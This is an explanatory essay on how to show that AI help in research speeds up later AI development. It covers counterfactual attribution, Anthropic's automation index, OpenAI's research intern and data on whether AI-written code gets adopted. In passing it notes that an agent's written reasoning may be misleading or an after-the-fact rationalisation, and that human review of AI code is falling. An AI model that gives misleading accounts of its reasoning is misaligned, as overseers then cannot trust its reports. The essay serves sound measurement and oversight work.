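# What it takes to show that AI contributions to research speed up later AI development

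## The claim and the causal chain behind it

Companies that develop AI use their existing systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments, sort training data and suggest research ideas, while people set the direction and decide what to keep. It is harder than it looks to establish whether this help causes later AI systems to be better, or to arrive sooner, than if human researchers had worked without it.

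The leading AI companies already use their own best models to build better ones, often before releasing them. This was a key finding of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). Nobody seriously disputes the practice, but observers disagree about what it means. Some see the start of the feedback loop that I. J. Good described in the 1960s, in which a machine smarter than its makers designs even smarter machines. Others see a tool, comparable to the spreadsheet that replaced paper. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was roughly twice as fast as before, and judged AI the probable main cause.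 Understanding what such a finding claims, and what could make it false, requires a rough picture of how these models are made.

### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is built around a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values. Training sets those values. The network processes text, code and practice tasks in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the values slightly to improve the results. The company developing the model chooses the training method and supplies the computation, or "compute", from large clusters of specialised chips.

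*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research as a cycle. Researchers come up with ideas and rank them, design experiments, run them and analyse the results, which suggest further ideas. For example, a team might suspect that a model would learn more if a filter removed near-identical web pages from its training data. Testing the filter on a full-sized model would tie up much of the company's hardware for weeks, so the team trains several small models of different sizes, with and without the filter, and checks whether the advantage holds as the models grow. Someone has to write the code for the filter and the experiment, and someone has to notice if a run crashes at night. Toner and colleagues divide this work roughly by job title. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide how to use the limited compute, while research engineers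 write and repair code, monitor runs and build datasets. At the time of their workshop, AI appeared to help most with the engineering work.

Many ideas fail in the small experiments. The company combines the ones that work in a full training run. The network first learns to predict text (pretraining) and then practises on tasks where a scoring program rewards success (reinforcement learning). Chan and colleagues note that engineers manage large runs with rules of thumb and corrections made during the run. Data on how well AI can help with this remain limited. After training, the company tests the model for capability and safety, and its own staff start using it.

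The finished model then helps develop its successor by writing code for experiments. It may also grade answers or filter data for the successor's training, which Toner and colleagues say already happens on a massive scale. One employee of a frontier company told their workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

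### What counts as progress

A better model can come from more compute or from better methods. Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a laboratory that can match last year's model with a third of the compute has tripled its efficiency. As a simple measure, the paper uses the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. That amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. GPT-2 is now a very low bar, and the paper adds that a fuller account would have to cover what models can do in use and how far the gains depend on scale.

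The two sources of progress, more training compute and more efficient methods, multiply. If a company doubles its training compute and halves the compute its methods require, it gains a factor of four in what Cotra (2026) calls effective compute in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. On a logarithmic scale, half of that gain came from buying chips, and AI-written code does not explain that half.

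Capability is hard to measure because any one benchmark, meaning a standard set of test problems, soon becomes too easy. A capability index therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark along with the ability of each model, which puts old and new models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic has an internal version, AECI. If a company's models gained 10 points a year on such an index and now gain 20, its acceleration, the current rate divided by the earlier one, is 2. This figure doesn't show what caused the acceleration. The index is also limited by the benchmarks it includes, and Chan and colleagues point out that those for AI research mostly cover software engineering and neglect the choice of what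 to investigate.

### Four claims that sound alike

"AI is speeding up AI" can mean at least four things:

1. AI did some of the work.
2. AI made researchers more productive.
3. AI made models improve faster.
4. Each improvement made the next one come faster.

AI can do most of a laboratory's coding without making its researchers more productive. A laboratory of a hundred researchers could hand nine-tenths of its coding to AI agents and still finish no more experiments a month than before, if the researchers spent the hours they saved on reading, testing and repairing the agents' code. Toner and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down. Published figures often measure only the amount of work done. Anthropic states that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, which, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve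 autonomously?*, means that the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. That figure measures the share of tasks Claude leads, not how much faster the research goes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

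Suppose the agents get better and each researcher can prepare twice as many experiments. The uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises people's output, is now 2. But the laboratory has no more chips than before, so the experiments queue and the models still gain 10 points a year. Real bottlenecks are rarely this complete, but even a partial one can greatly reduce the gain, as a simplified version of Cotra's arithmetic shows. Suppose half of the 10 points come from growing compute and half from better methods. To gain 20 points a year with compute growing as before, better methods must contribute 15 points instead of 5. If the rate of discovering better methods is proportional to the square root of researchers' labour times the square root of the chips available for experiments, tripling that rate with the same chips takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the inputs,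 Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes a four- to ninefold speed-up of labour, and more once the easy discoveries run out.

Suppose the agents now learn to discard hopeless experiments before running them on the chips. The models then gain 15 points a year for three years, because each new model is a better researcher but faces harder problems. Progress is faster than before, but it is no longer accelerating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) draws a related distinction between systems that improve the products of research, such as the efficiency of training, and systems that improve the research process itself. Gains of 15, 20 and 27 points would look more like compounding, though researchers would still have to rule out a growing budget as the cause. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold where an improvement in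 research ability yields enough further productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty. This balance is closely related to loop gain, the further improvement that one unit of improvement causes after a full round of development.

### The quarrel over "recursive self-improvement"

People who believe that AI improvements feed on one another usually call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree on what the term covers. In the broad sense, AI systems help build better successors, which then help more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term this way and treats full autonomy as a special case that could make the process explosive. It explains that "self" means only that AI improves AI, and that no single system has to rewrite itself. Others reserve the term for a system that designs and builds its successor with no human involvement, which is how The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic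 using AI to speed up its own development?* explains it.

The companies are split too, so the same facts can support opposite headlines. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in March 2026 that each model is built by the one before it, but that the process was not yet fully automated. That may qualify as recursive self-improvement under the broad definition, but it does not under the strict one. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that a modest version has been under way for years, since researchers have used one generation of models to write code for the next.

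The terms involve two separate questions, how much of the work people still do and whether progress speeds up. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, even a fully automated laboratory may fail to accelerate if ideas become harder to find or if chips or data run short, whereas Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the disputed term and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. The broad sense of recursive self-improvement is more useful for weighing evidence because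 it leaves both questions open.

### From one contribution to a faster field

If an AI agent thought of the filter for near-identical web pages, six things would have to be true for the filter to count as a case of AI speeding up AI development.

1. *Contribution.* The agent really supplied the idea, the code, an experiment or an analysis, and did not merely type out what a researcher had dictated.
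2. *Adoption.* The company used the filter on the data for a later model. A promising result in an abandoned folder changes nothing.
3. *Effect on the later model.* The filter made that model better or cheaper to train. An advantage in small experiments can shrink or vanish in the full run.
4. *Difference from what humans would have done.* Without the agent, the company would have had no equally good filter in time.
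5. *Faster overall progress.* The gain was large enough, or one of enough similar gains, to raise the pace at which the company's models improve, after subtracting the chips and staff time that the agents used up.
6. *Repetition.* The better model then made larger or quicker contributions to its own successor.

Strong evidence for one link can be weak evidence for the next. A company may have complete records of which lines of code its models wrote without knowing whether those lines mattered. The fourth link is particularly easy to skip. If a researcher would have found the same filter two months later, the agent's contribution was two months of filtered data, unless the full run began during those months. In that case, without the agent, a whole generation of models would have been trained on unfiltered data.

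Thousands of small AI contributions might add up to a real acceleration even if nobody could trace any one of them to a result. An investigator can therefore also start from the overall pace of progress and try to estimate the attributable share, which is the part of the acceleration that would vanish if AI assistance were removed. Whether the investigator starts from individual contributions or from the overall pace, the argument requires a comparison with a hypothetical laboratory that lacks those contributions.

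### The laboratory nobody observes

In standard statistical notation, let T₁ be the date on which a laboratory reaches some level of capability with AI help, and T₀ the date on which the same laboratory would have reached it without that help. Statisticians call these dates potential outcomes, and the effect of AI help is T₀ − T₁. If the laboratory reached that level in September 2026 and would otherwise have reached it in March 2027, AI saved it six months. We can observe only one of the two dates, so the other, the counterfactual, has to be estimated from other evidence.

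"Without AI help" also needs to be defined. It could mean removing a single contribution, removing this year's models but keeping last year's, or removing every AI tool, including code completion. Analysts must then decide how the laboratory would have used the freed resources, since the chips that run the agents would be available for experiments and the money might have hired more people. Each choice gives a different T₀, so two analysts can agree on every recorded fact and still disagree about the size of AI's effect.

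A patient can't both take and forgo a drug, so medical researchers never observe both outcomes. If they assign the drug at random, the two groups are alike on average, and the difference between them estimates the drug's average effect. Researchers can randomise tasks in the same way, and Chan and colleagues include randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI among their proposed measures. Randomising whole laboratories is harder because there are few at the frontier, they copy one another's methods (which blurs any comparison), and none is likely to give up AI for a year because of a random assignment.

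Comparisons without random assignment, such as a laboratory before and after it adopted coding agents, are open to confounding. A confounder is a factor that affects both AI use and the pace of progress, so that the two rise together without one causing the other. Money is an obvious candidate. A company that raises several billion dollars can buy chips for both more AI agents and larger training runs. AI use and capability would then rise together over the following year even if the agents contributed nothing. Causation can also run the other way, since better models are more useful and so attract more use. Under Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, the threshold for dramatic acceleration requires both that progress run at twice its fastest sustained earlier rate and that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs.

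Even a flawless experiment would answer only one of two questions that people tend to merge. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, separates the effects of causes from the causes of effects. "Will AI help speed up a laboratory like this one?" is about the effect of a cause, which an experiment can measure. "Did this model arrive early because an AI found that filter?" is about the cause of something that has already happened, like the question a court faces when it assigns blame. Dawid holds that questions of this second kind appear to require some counterfactual reasoning, and that researchers have underrated how hard that reasoning is to model. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) traces this warning to John Stuart Mill, who remarked in 1843 that it is generally much easier to find the effect of a given cause than the cause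 of a given effect.

Knowing how much AI help raises the average success rate can leave wide uncertainty about whether it made the difference in a particular project. Suppose a company randomly assigns AI help to hundreds of research projects, and 30% succeed without help and 60% with it. On average, help adds 30 percentage points. If help never causes a project to fail, 30 of every 60 assisted successes would have happened anyway, so the chance that AI made the difference in any one of them is 50%. But if help rescues some projects and derails others, the 30 in every 100 that would have succeeded alone could all be among the 40 that fail with help. AI would then have made the difference in all 60 successes. The trial results are consistent with both cases and everything in between, and a bigger trial wouldn't narrow the range. That takes evidence from the project itself about what the AI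 supplied and what the people working on it already had.

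## Identifying what the AI contributed

Someone had to decide that the training data was worth improving, think of the filter for near-identical web pages, write it, test it, judge the result and decide to use it in the full run. A researcher may have done some of this and an AI agent the rest, so "An AI made the filter" could mean that the agent found the problem unprompted or that it wrote twenty lines of code a researcher had asked for.

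### Six steps and the traces they leave

Research work can be divided much more finely than this. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database economists use to look up the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. Epoch AI's researchers split a task wherever AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. Splitting tasks this way also helps with attribution, because a company that logs "built the filter" as a single task can't tell afterwards who thought of the filter.

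An investigator would look in different places for evidence about the six steps behind the filter. In the table below, a commit is a saved change to the code, stored with a time and an author's name.

| Step | Where to look | Sign that the AI supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Planning notes, first prompt | The agent raised the problem before any person did |
| Having the idea | Prompts and the agent's replies | The prompt gives only a goal, and the method first appears in a reply |
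| Writing the code | Commits, matched to agent sessions | The agent worked out details that the prompt left open |
| Running the experiment | Agent logs, job records from the chips | The agent chose the settings, started the runs and dealt with failures |
| Interpreting the result | Analysis files, staff messages | The agent drew the conclusion and people checked it |
| Deciding to use it | Decision notes, launch approvals | People adopted the agent's recommendation largely unchanged |

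The exact wording of a prompt often shows whether the researcher or the agent had the idea. If the researcher typed "remove every page that shares more than 80% of its text with another", the agent supplied only the code. If she typed "find out why the model keeps repeating itself", and the agent counted the duplicated pages and proposed a filter, it supplied the idea as well.

Agents leave a much fuller record of their work than people do. Chan and colleagues count this as an advantage, since logs and intermediate outputs make AI work easier to audit than the equivalent human work. But it also creates a bias, because an investigator who works from the logs sees nearly everything the agent did and only part of what the people thought. For example, the logs may show that an agent suggested a filter to a researcher, but not that a colleague had suggested the same filter to her over lunch. Chan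 and colleagues also warn that an agent's written reasoning may be misleading, or a rationalisation after the fact, so the investigator can't take it at face value.

Privileged access doesn't remove the ambiguity, since much of the confidential evidence that METR examined at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't assess most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it with the stated aim of not helping other developers.

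### Why authorship is not contribution

Commits are easy to count by author, but the count credits the wrong contributor when one supplies the idea and the other types the code. If a researcher explains a filter line by line and lets an agent type it, the commit carries the agent's name. When she gets the idea from an agent and types the code herself, the commit carries her name.

In a study of sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. The study covered users in many occupations, not just AI researchers. Working out how to do something can be the hard part, so the agent's contribution may be more than clerical. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. A person chose to work on this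 problem, but the crashes made that choice fairly obvious. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company would have expected the work to take two to three days.

The useful question about each step is what the AI supplied that the people did not already have. Published statistics rarely show this, and the most widely quoted ones are not designed to.

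### Shares of AI-written code

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's production codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The figure credits Claude only with lines that Anthropic's tracking software can attribute to it. The company considers the figure conservative because the tracking has gaps and because other software automatically generated some of the unattributed lines. Anthropic's leaders have also estimated that the share is 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Experimental code is closer to research, but this higher figure was not measured.

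For Google, Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 statement by its parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50% of new code, but they give no definition. "Generates" could cover anything from an autocomplete suggestion that an engineer accepted to a program that an agent wrote alone, and "new code" may or may not include code that was rejected in review. The figures of 80% for Anthropic and 50% for Google therefore don't show that Anthropic relies more on AI. Both figures also cover whole companies, whose engineers write billing systems and phone apps as well as training code.

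Even a perfectly defined share of AI-written code would not show how much human work the AI replaced. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and an agent adds 400 more, AI writes 80% of the code, but the engineer still writes as much as before. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. If its typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times the 2024 amount, though some of that 20% is automatically generated.

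Lines of code also differ greatly in importance. One line can set the learning rate, which controls how strongly a training algorithm adjusts the network after each batch, and a bad choice can ruin a run that costs millions. A tool for drawing charts may take two thousand lines. The share of code written by AI also leaves out every step that produces no code, such as deciding to drop an idea before anyone writes a program for it.

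### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure that comes closer to showing what AI contributed. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publicly report how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how each laboratory divides its compute. Its R&D Automation Index covers the first of these.

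The index rates work, not lines of code. Anthropic reconstructs what its staff and agents did from internal records, including messages on the workplace chat system Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* It then places the work on a scale that Epoch AI devised for its own list of tasks:

- 0, not used: AI adds nothing.
- 1, marginal: AI is handy for looking things up or polishing text, but doesn't change how people do the work.
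- 2, assists: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- 3, collaborates: AI does large chunks under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together.
- 4, leads: AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result.
- 5, autonomous: AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

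At level 3, the researcher would tell the agent to write a filter for near-identical pages, read the code herself, and then tell the agent which small models to train. At level 4, she would ask it to find out whether duplicated text was hurting the model and, if so, to fix the problem. She would still choose the question and approve the answer. At level 5, according to Anthropic's description as reported by Mint, the AI would find the problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without her.

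Claude's 26% is the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report by Soni, gives the starting point as 1% in March, a small difference. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Anthropic placed none of the measured work at level 5, so at least 64% was at level 3.

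If the ratings are sound, they are good evidence that Claude does much more than follow detailed instructions. At level 4 the method comes largely from the AI, which can't be inferred from the share of code it wrote. But the steep rise has more than one possible explanation. Because the scale uses whole-number levels, a modest improvement in reliability could move many similar tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" within a few months.

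AI's share of projects can also rise because the body of work grows. A laboratory might have 100 projects of equal weight, all led by people, and then let agents lead 35 extra clean-up jobs that nobody had found time for. AI would then lead 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, without having taken over any of the original 100. Anthropic's staff use Claude for work of this kind. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Such work may be valuable, but it should be counted separately from work that AI took over from researchers. The share also depends on the weights, since a five-minute repair and a month-long study could count equally or in proportion to the hours they take.

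The choice of rater can also introduce error. Epoch AI's researchers call their use of the scale quite subjective, and they were people judging broad types of task. Anthropic used its own models to rate its work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model might take an agent's fluent progress report as proof that the agent was in charge. It would also miss decisions that researchers made in unrecorded conversations, which would inflate the AI's share even if the model had no bias in favour of AI.

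Raters can be tested for bias. In a different study, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had steered a session off course and asked a Claude model to judge whether the researcher or another model had proposed the better next step. To check that the judge didn't simply favor models, the company repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An equivalent test of the index would mix in projects that people are known to have led, with the names removed, and count how many the raters credited to Claude. Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators to monitor its metrics, and they would be well placed to run this test.

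### OpenAI's "research intern"

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

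The claim is about what a system can do, whereas Anthropic's index measures how much of the work AI does. An intern who can do a three-day task might be given one such task a month or ten a week, and might need help with most of them. OpenAI reports that over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure doesn't distinguish tasks that needed one light correction, which could still count as "leads" on Epoch AI's scale, from tasks that needed constant steering, which could not.

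OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of tasks, measuring it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. In January 2026 most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. That fits the rest of the evidence that people choose the direction, though tokens are a poor measure of decisions. A decision to stop a project takes only a few words and may matter more than a week of code, so planning's small share of tokens can understate what AI contributes to it. The share of lines of code that AI writes can overstate its contribution to research for the same reason.

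Some of OpenAI's most persuasive evidence is simpler and involves no AI rater. Researchers now post less often on an internal channel used to ask other teams for technical help. Several teams saw fewer people come to their troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where researchers now ask these questions. If the agents only typed what researchers already knew, the researchers would still be asking their colleagues for help.

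### What companies could record

Most of these figures come from records that companies kept for other purposes. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that companies and outside organisations could collect deliberately. Some are experiments, such as tests of AI on research tasks, and some are staff surveys. Others come from daily operations or accounts, such as headcount, the division of compute, and compute's share of research spending. Several measure how well people can oversee automated research and have little to do with attribution. Three would help fill gaps in the six-step record.

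The most useful way to identify what an AI contributed is a short questionnaire that staff would complete whenever they made a major decision, such as launching a training run. It would ask whether an AI generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, made a recommendation that people adopted without significant change, or raised a risk that changed the outcome. Code statistics don't capture any of these contributions. The answers would be subjective, and Chan and colleagues suspect that researchers might understate the AI's part to protect their reputations.

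Time-tracking software could record how much of the day researchers spend writing code or designing experiments, and how much they spend prompting agents and reviewing their output. A large shift towards prompting and reviewing would be strong evidence of automation. But the software can't record someone thinking about a problem on the way home, and researchers also divide their time differently when their company changes its priorities.

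Companies could also label the AI-written parts of each piece of work. Chan and colleagues suggest this as a way to trace defects, since most outputs mix human and AI work, and they point to a labelling standard proposed by Cursor, which makes a code editor. Labels attached at the time would be much more reliable than reconstructing authorship later from chat messages. They would show only who wrote each part, though, so an investigator would also need the prompts.

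Chan and colleagues also propose a list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. The list would show the most that an agent was allowed to do alone, but not what any agent did. If no agent has permission to change the data for a full training run, then a person decided to adopt the filter, or at least approved it.

### Research, data and revenue

AI systems can improve their successors without doing any research, and a claim about AI contributions has to say which routes it includes.

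An agent that suggests a filter, writes an experiment or repairs a training run clearly contributes to research, even if a person directs its every move. Requiring autonomy would exclude most of what AI now contributes. According to Globaia's summary of METR's investigation, the speed-up at Anthropic came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

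Training data is harder to classify. If a model writes a million practice answers by following a recipe that researchers designed, or grades a million answers against their marking scheme, it supplies training material, as a publisher does when it licenses its archive. The researchers supplied the method, so the model's work is an input to the next model and not a contribution to research. It becomes a contribution to research if the AI designs the recipe, for example by identifying that the new model is weak at geometry and devising exercises to correct it. The thousand practice environments that one employee produced with internal AI tools also count as a contribution to research, because an environment is a program that someone would otherwise have had to write.

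Routine AI-generated data and AI grading may still matter a great deal to the finished model, so researchers must specify whether a laboratory "without AI" also loses these. Removing them along with AI's research help will usually delay the model more than removing the research help alone, so the two effects need separate estimates.

Revenue is the most indirect route. Customers pay for an AI product, and the company spends the money on chips that train a better model. The product helped cause the better model but contributed nothing to the research, since the same revenue from any other product would have paid for the same chips. Advertising has likewise funded much of Google's AI research without contributing to the research itself. An agent that rewrites a program to run twice as fast also gives the laboratory more computation to work with, but this counts as a contribution because the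 agent supplied the code.

### When neither would have succeeded alone

Many contributions are joint, and for some of them no percentage split of the credit can be right. Suppose a researcher reads samples of a model's output and suspects that near-identical pages in the training data cause its repetitiveness. Every method she knows for finding such pages is too slow for billions of documents. She tells an agent what she suspects, and it tries 400 variations and finds one that is fast enough. The resulting filter cuts the compute needed for training by 3%. She would not have had the filter without the agent, and the agent would have worked on something else if it had only been told to improve the data.

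The researcher and the agent together produce a 3% saving, but neither produces any saving alone. Removing either one eliminates the whole saving, so each makes a difference of 3%. These differences add up to 6%, twice the actual saving.

In other cases a split does make sense. If the researcher's work alone had saved 1%, the agent's alone 2%, and the two together 3%, then removing either would lose exactly the saving it had added, and one could fairly credit the agent with two-thirds. The filter needed both parts, so its 3% can't be divided between them, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its length and its width. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for such cases, would give each half the credit, but that is a convention for sharing credit, which an investigator could not discover in the logs.

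One could still calculate many percentages from the logs. The agent might have written 98% of the lines and put in 95% of the working hours, while the researcher made three of the four main decisions. These figures could all be accurate, but none would be the agent's share of the 3%. An attributable share needs the same caution. Even if removing AI would eliminate most of an acceleration, people may be responsible for more than the small remainder, because removing them might eliminate all of it.

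In April 2026, Anthropic published a real case in which its researchers gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two researchers scored about 23% after roughly a week. The agents scored 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, though the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment.

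The comparison is good evidence that the agents contributed something the two researchers had not found in their week, even allowing for the agents' longer hours. It can't show how much the agents' results depended on people, because both groups started with the same well-chosen problem and scoring method. Chan and colleagues propose comparisons that include a group of AI systems working alone. That group would have to find its own problem for the comparison to show how much the choice of problem contributed.

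## Showing that the contribution was adopted

A contribution has been adopted when the code, data or training method of a later AI system includes it. An agent may write a filter for near-identical web pages that works as intended, and the company may still train its next model on unfiltered data. This might happen because the reviewer finds the code too messy to maintain, the filter's advantage disappears in a bigger model, or the filter is ready a week after the training run began. There is plenty of published evidence on the early steps towards adoption but little on the last one.

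### Where a contribution can drop out

Software teams usually handle a change as a pull request. Someone proposes an edit to the shared code, automated tests check it, a colleague reads it, and the team merges it into the main codebase. If the change later causes problems, the team can revert it, which restores the old code. A new training method must also work in larger trials, and someone must then enable it for the final training run.

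| Stage | Evidence that the filter got this far | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It passes its tests | Test results for that exact version of the code | The tests may miss things the team cares about |
| A person approves it | Comments from a reviewer who did not write it | The reviewer may have skimmed it |
| The team merges it | A commit in the main codebase | Merged code may sit unused |
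| Nobody reverts it | The code is still there when the final run starts | Faults may not have come to light |
| It works at larger scale | Trials at several model sizes against a well-tuned alternative | The final run is larger than any trial |
| The final run uses it | The run's settings, code version and list of data files | Engineers may switch it off partway through |

The order varies, since researchers often run the larger trials before they merge anything. Merged code may also go unused. Large codebases often keep new features behind settings that are off by default, so the filter could sit in the main codebase for a year without removing a single page. The best proof of adoption is the record of the final run, which companies rarely publish.

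Tracing code can also miss adopted contributions. If a colleague uses the agent's idea but rewrites the program from scratch, the agent's pull request is rejected even though its idea goes into the model. And if the team drops a bad method because of an agent's analysis, only a record of the decision, such as Chan and colleagues' staff questionnaire, would show the agent's contribution.

### Passing tests and passing review

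Tests are easy to run, so most figures on AI coding ability give the share of tasks on which an agent's code passes them. METR's *Research Update* (2025) checked how much that share overstates what a project could use. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. In 38% of attempts, the agent's code passed the hidden tests that the developers had written for their own solutions.

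METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not perform its main function correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing submission, about a third of the time the original developer had taken for the whole task. They call this estimate very rough, but it suggests that code can fail review and still save someone work.

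The sample was small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addressed both problems. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problem reports. They were not told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

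Maintainers also reject some human work, so METR gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore expressed each AI model's acceptance rate as a share of that 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, compared with 35 points before it.

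Some of the rejected patches broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem, while others were just badly written. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after the maintainer objected. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may well be smaller now. Standards also differ between projects. A mature open-source library needs thorough documentation because hundreds of strangers work on it, but a researcher may not mind having none for an experiment they plan to delete next week. The share of tasks on which an agent passes the tests is therefore a poor estimate of the share of its work that a laboratory adopts, and the size of the error depends on the laboratory.

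### What a merge proves

A merged change is better evidence than a hypothetical verdict, because a working company has accepted the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of this kind, covering 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. The company had labelled about 90% of the April 2026 pull requests as AI-authored.

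Other things changed at the company during those months, so the factor of 2.09 is not all due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. They are more confident that AI raised output than in the exact figure, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

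Merge and revert rates are good evidence that the extra code did not cause a sudden collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly, whereas it should have jumped if AI had filled the codebase with plainly broken programs.

The merge and revert rates are much weaker evidence that quality held up. When the total number of pull requests grows, a stable merge rate still leaves more of them unmerged. At the reported rates, the average developer went from about two unmerged pull requests a month to nearly seven. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, even though they became a smaller share of the total.

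The company also changed how it reviewed code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, and automated reviewers did much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. A company that checks code less tends to merge more of it, whatever its quality, so the merge rate can stay steady while quality declines.

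Reverts are more informative because bad code can still cause trouble after a lenient reviewer approves it. But a revert happens only when someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change. Developers often repair faults with a new change instead, and bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while new features rose 2.1-fold. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase, which is mildly reassuring. None of these measures would detect code that works but is hard to maintain, or code that nobody needed.

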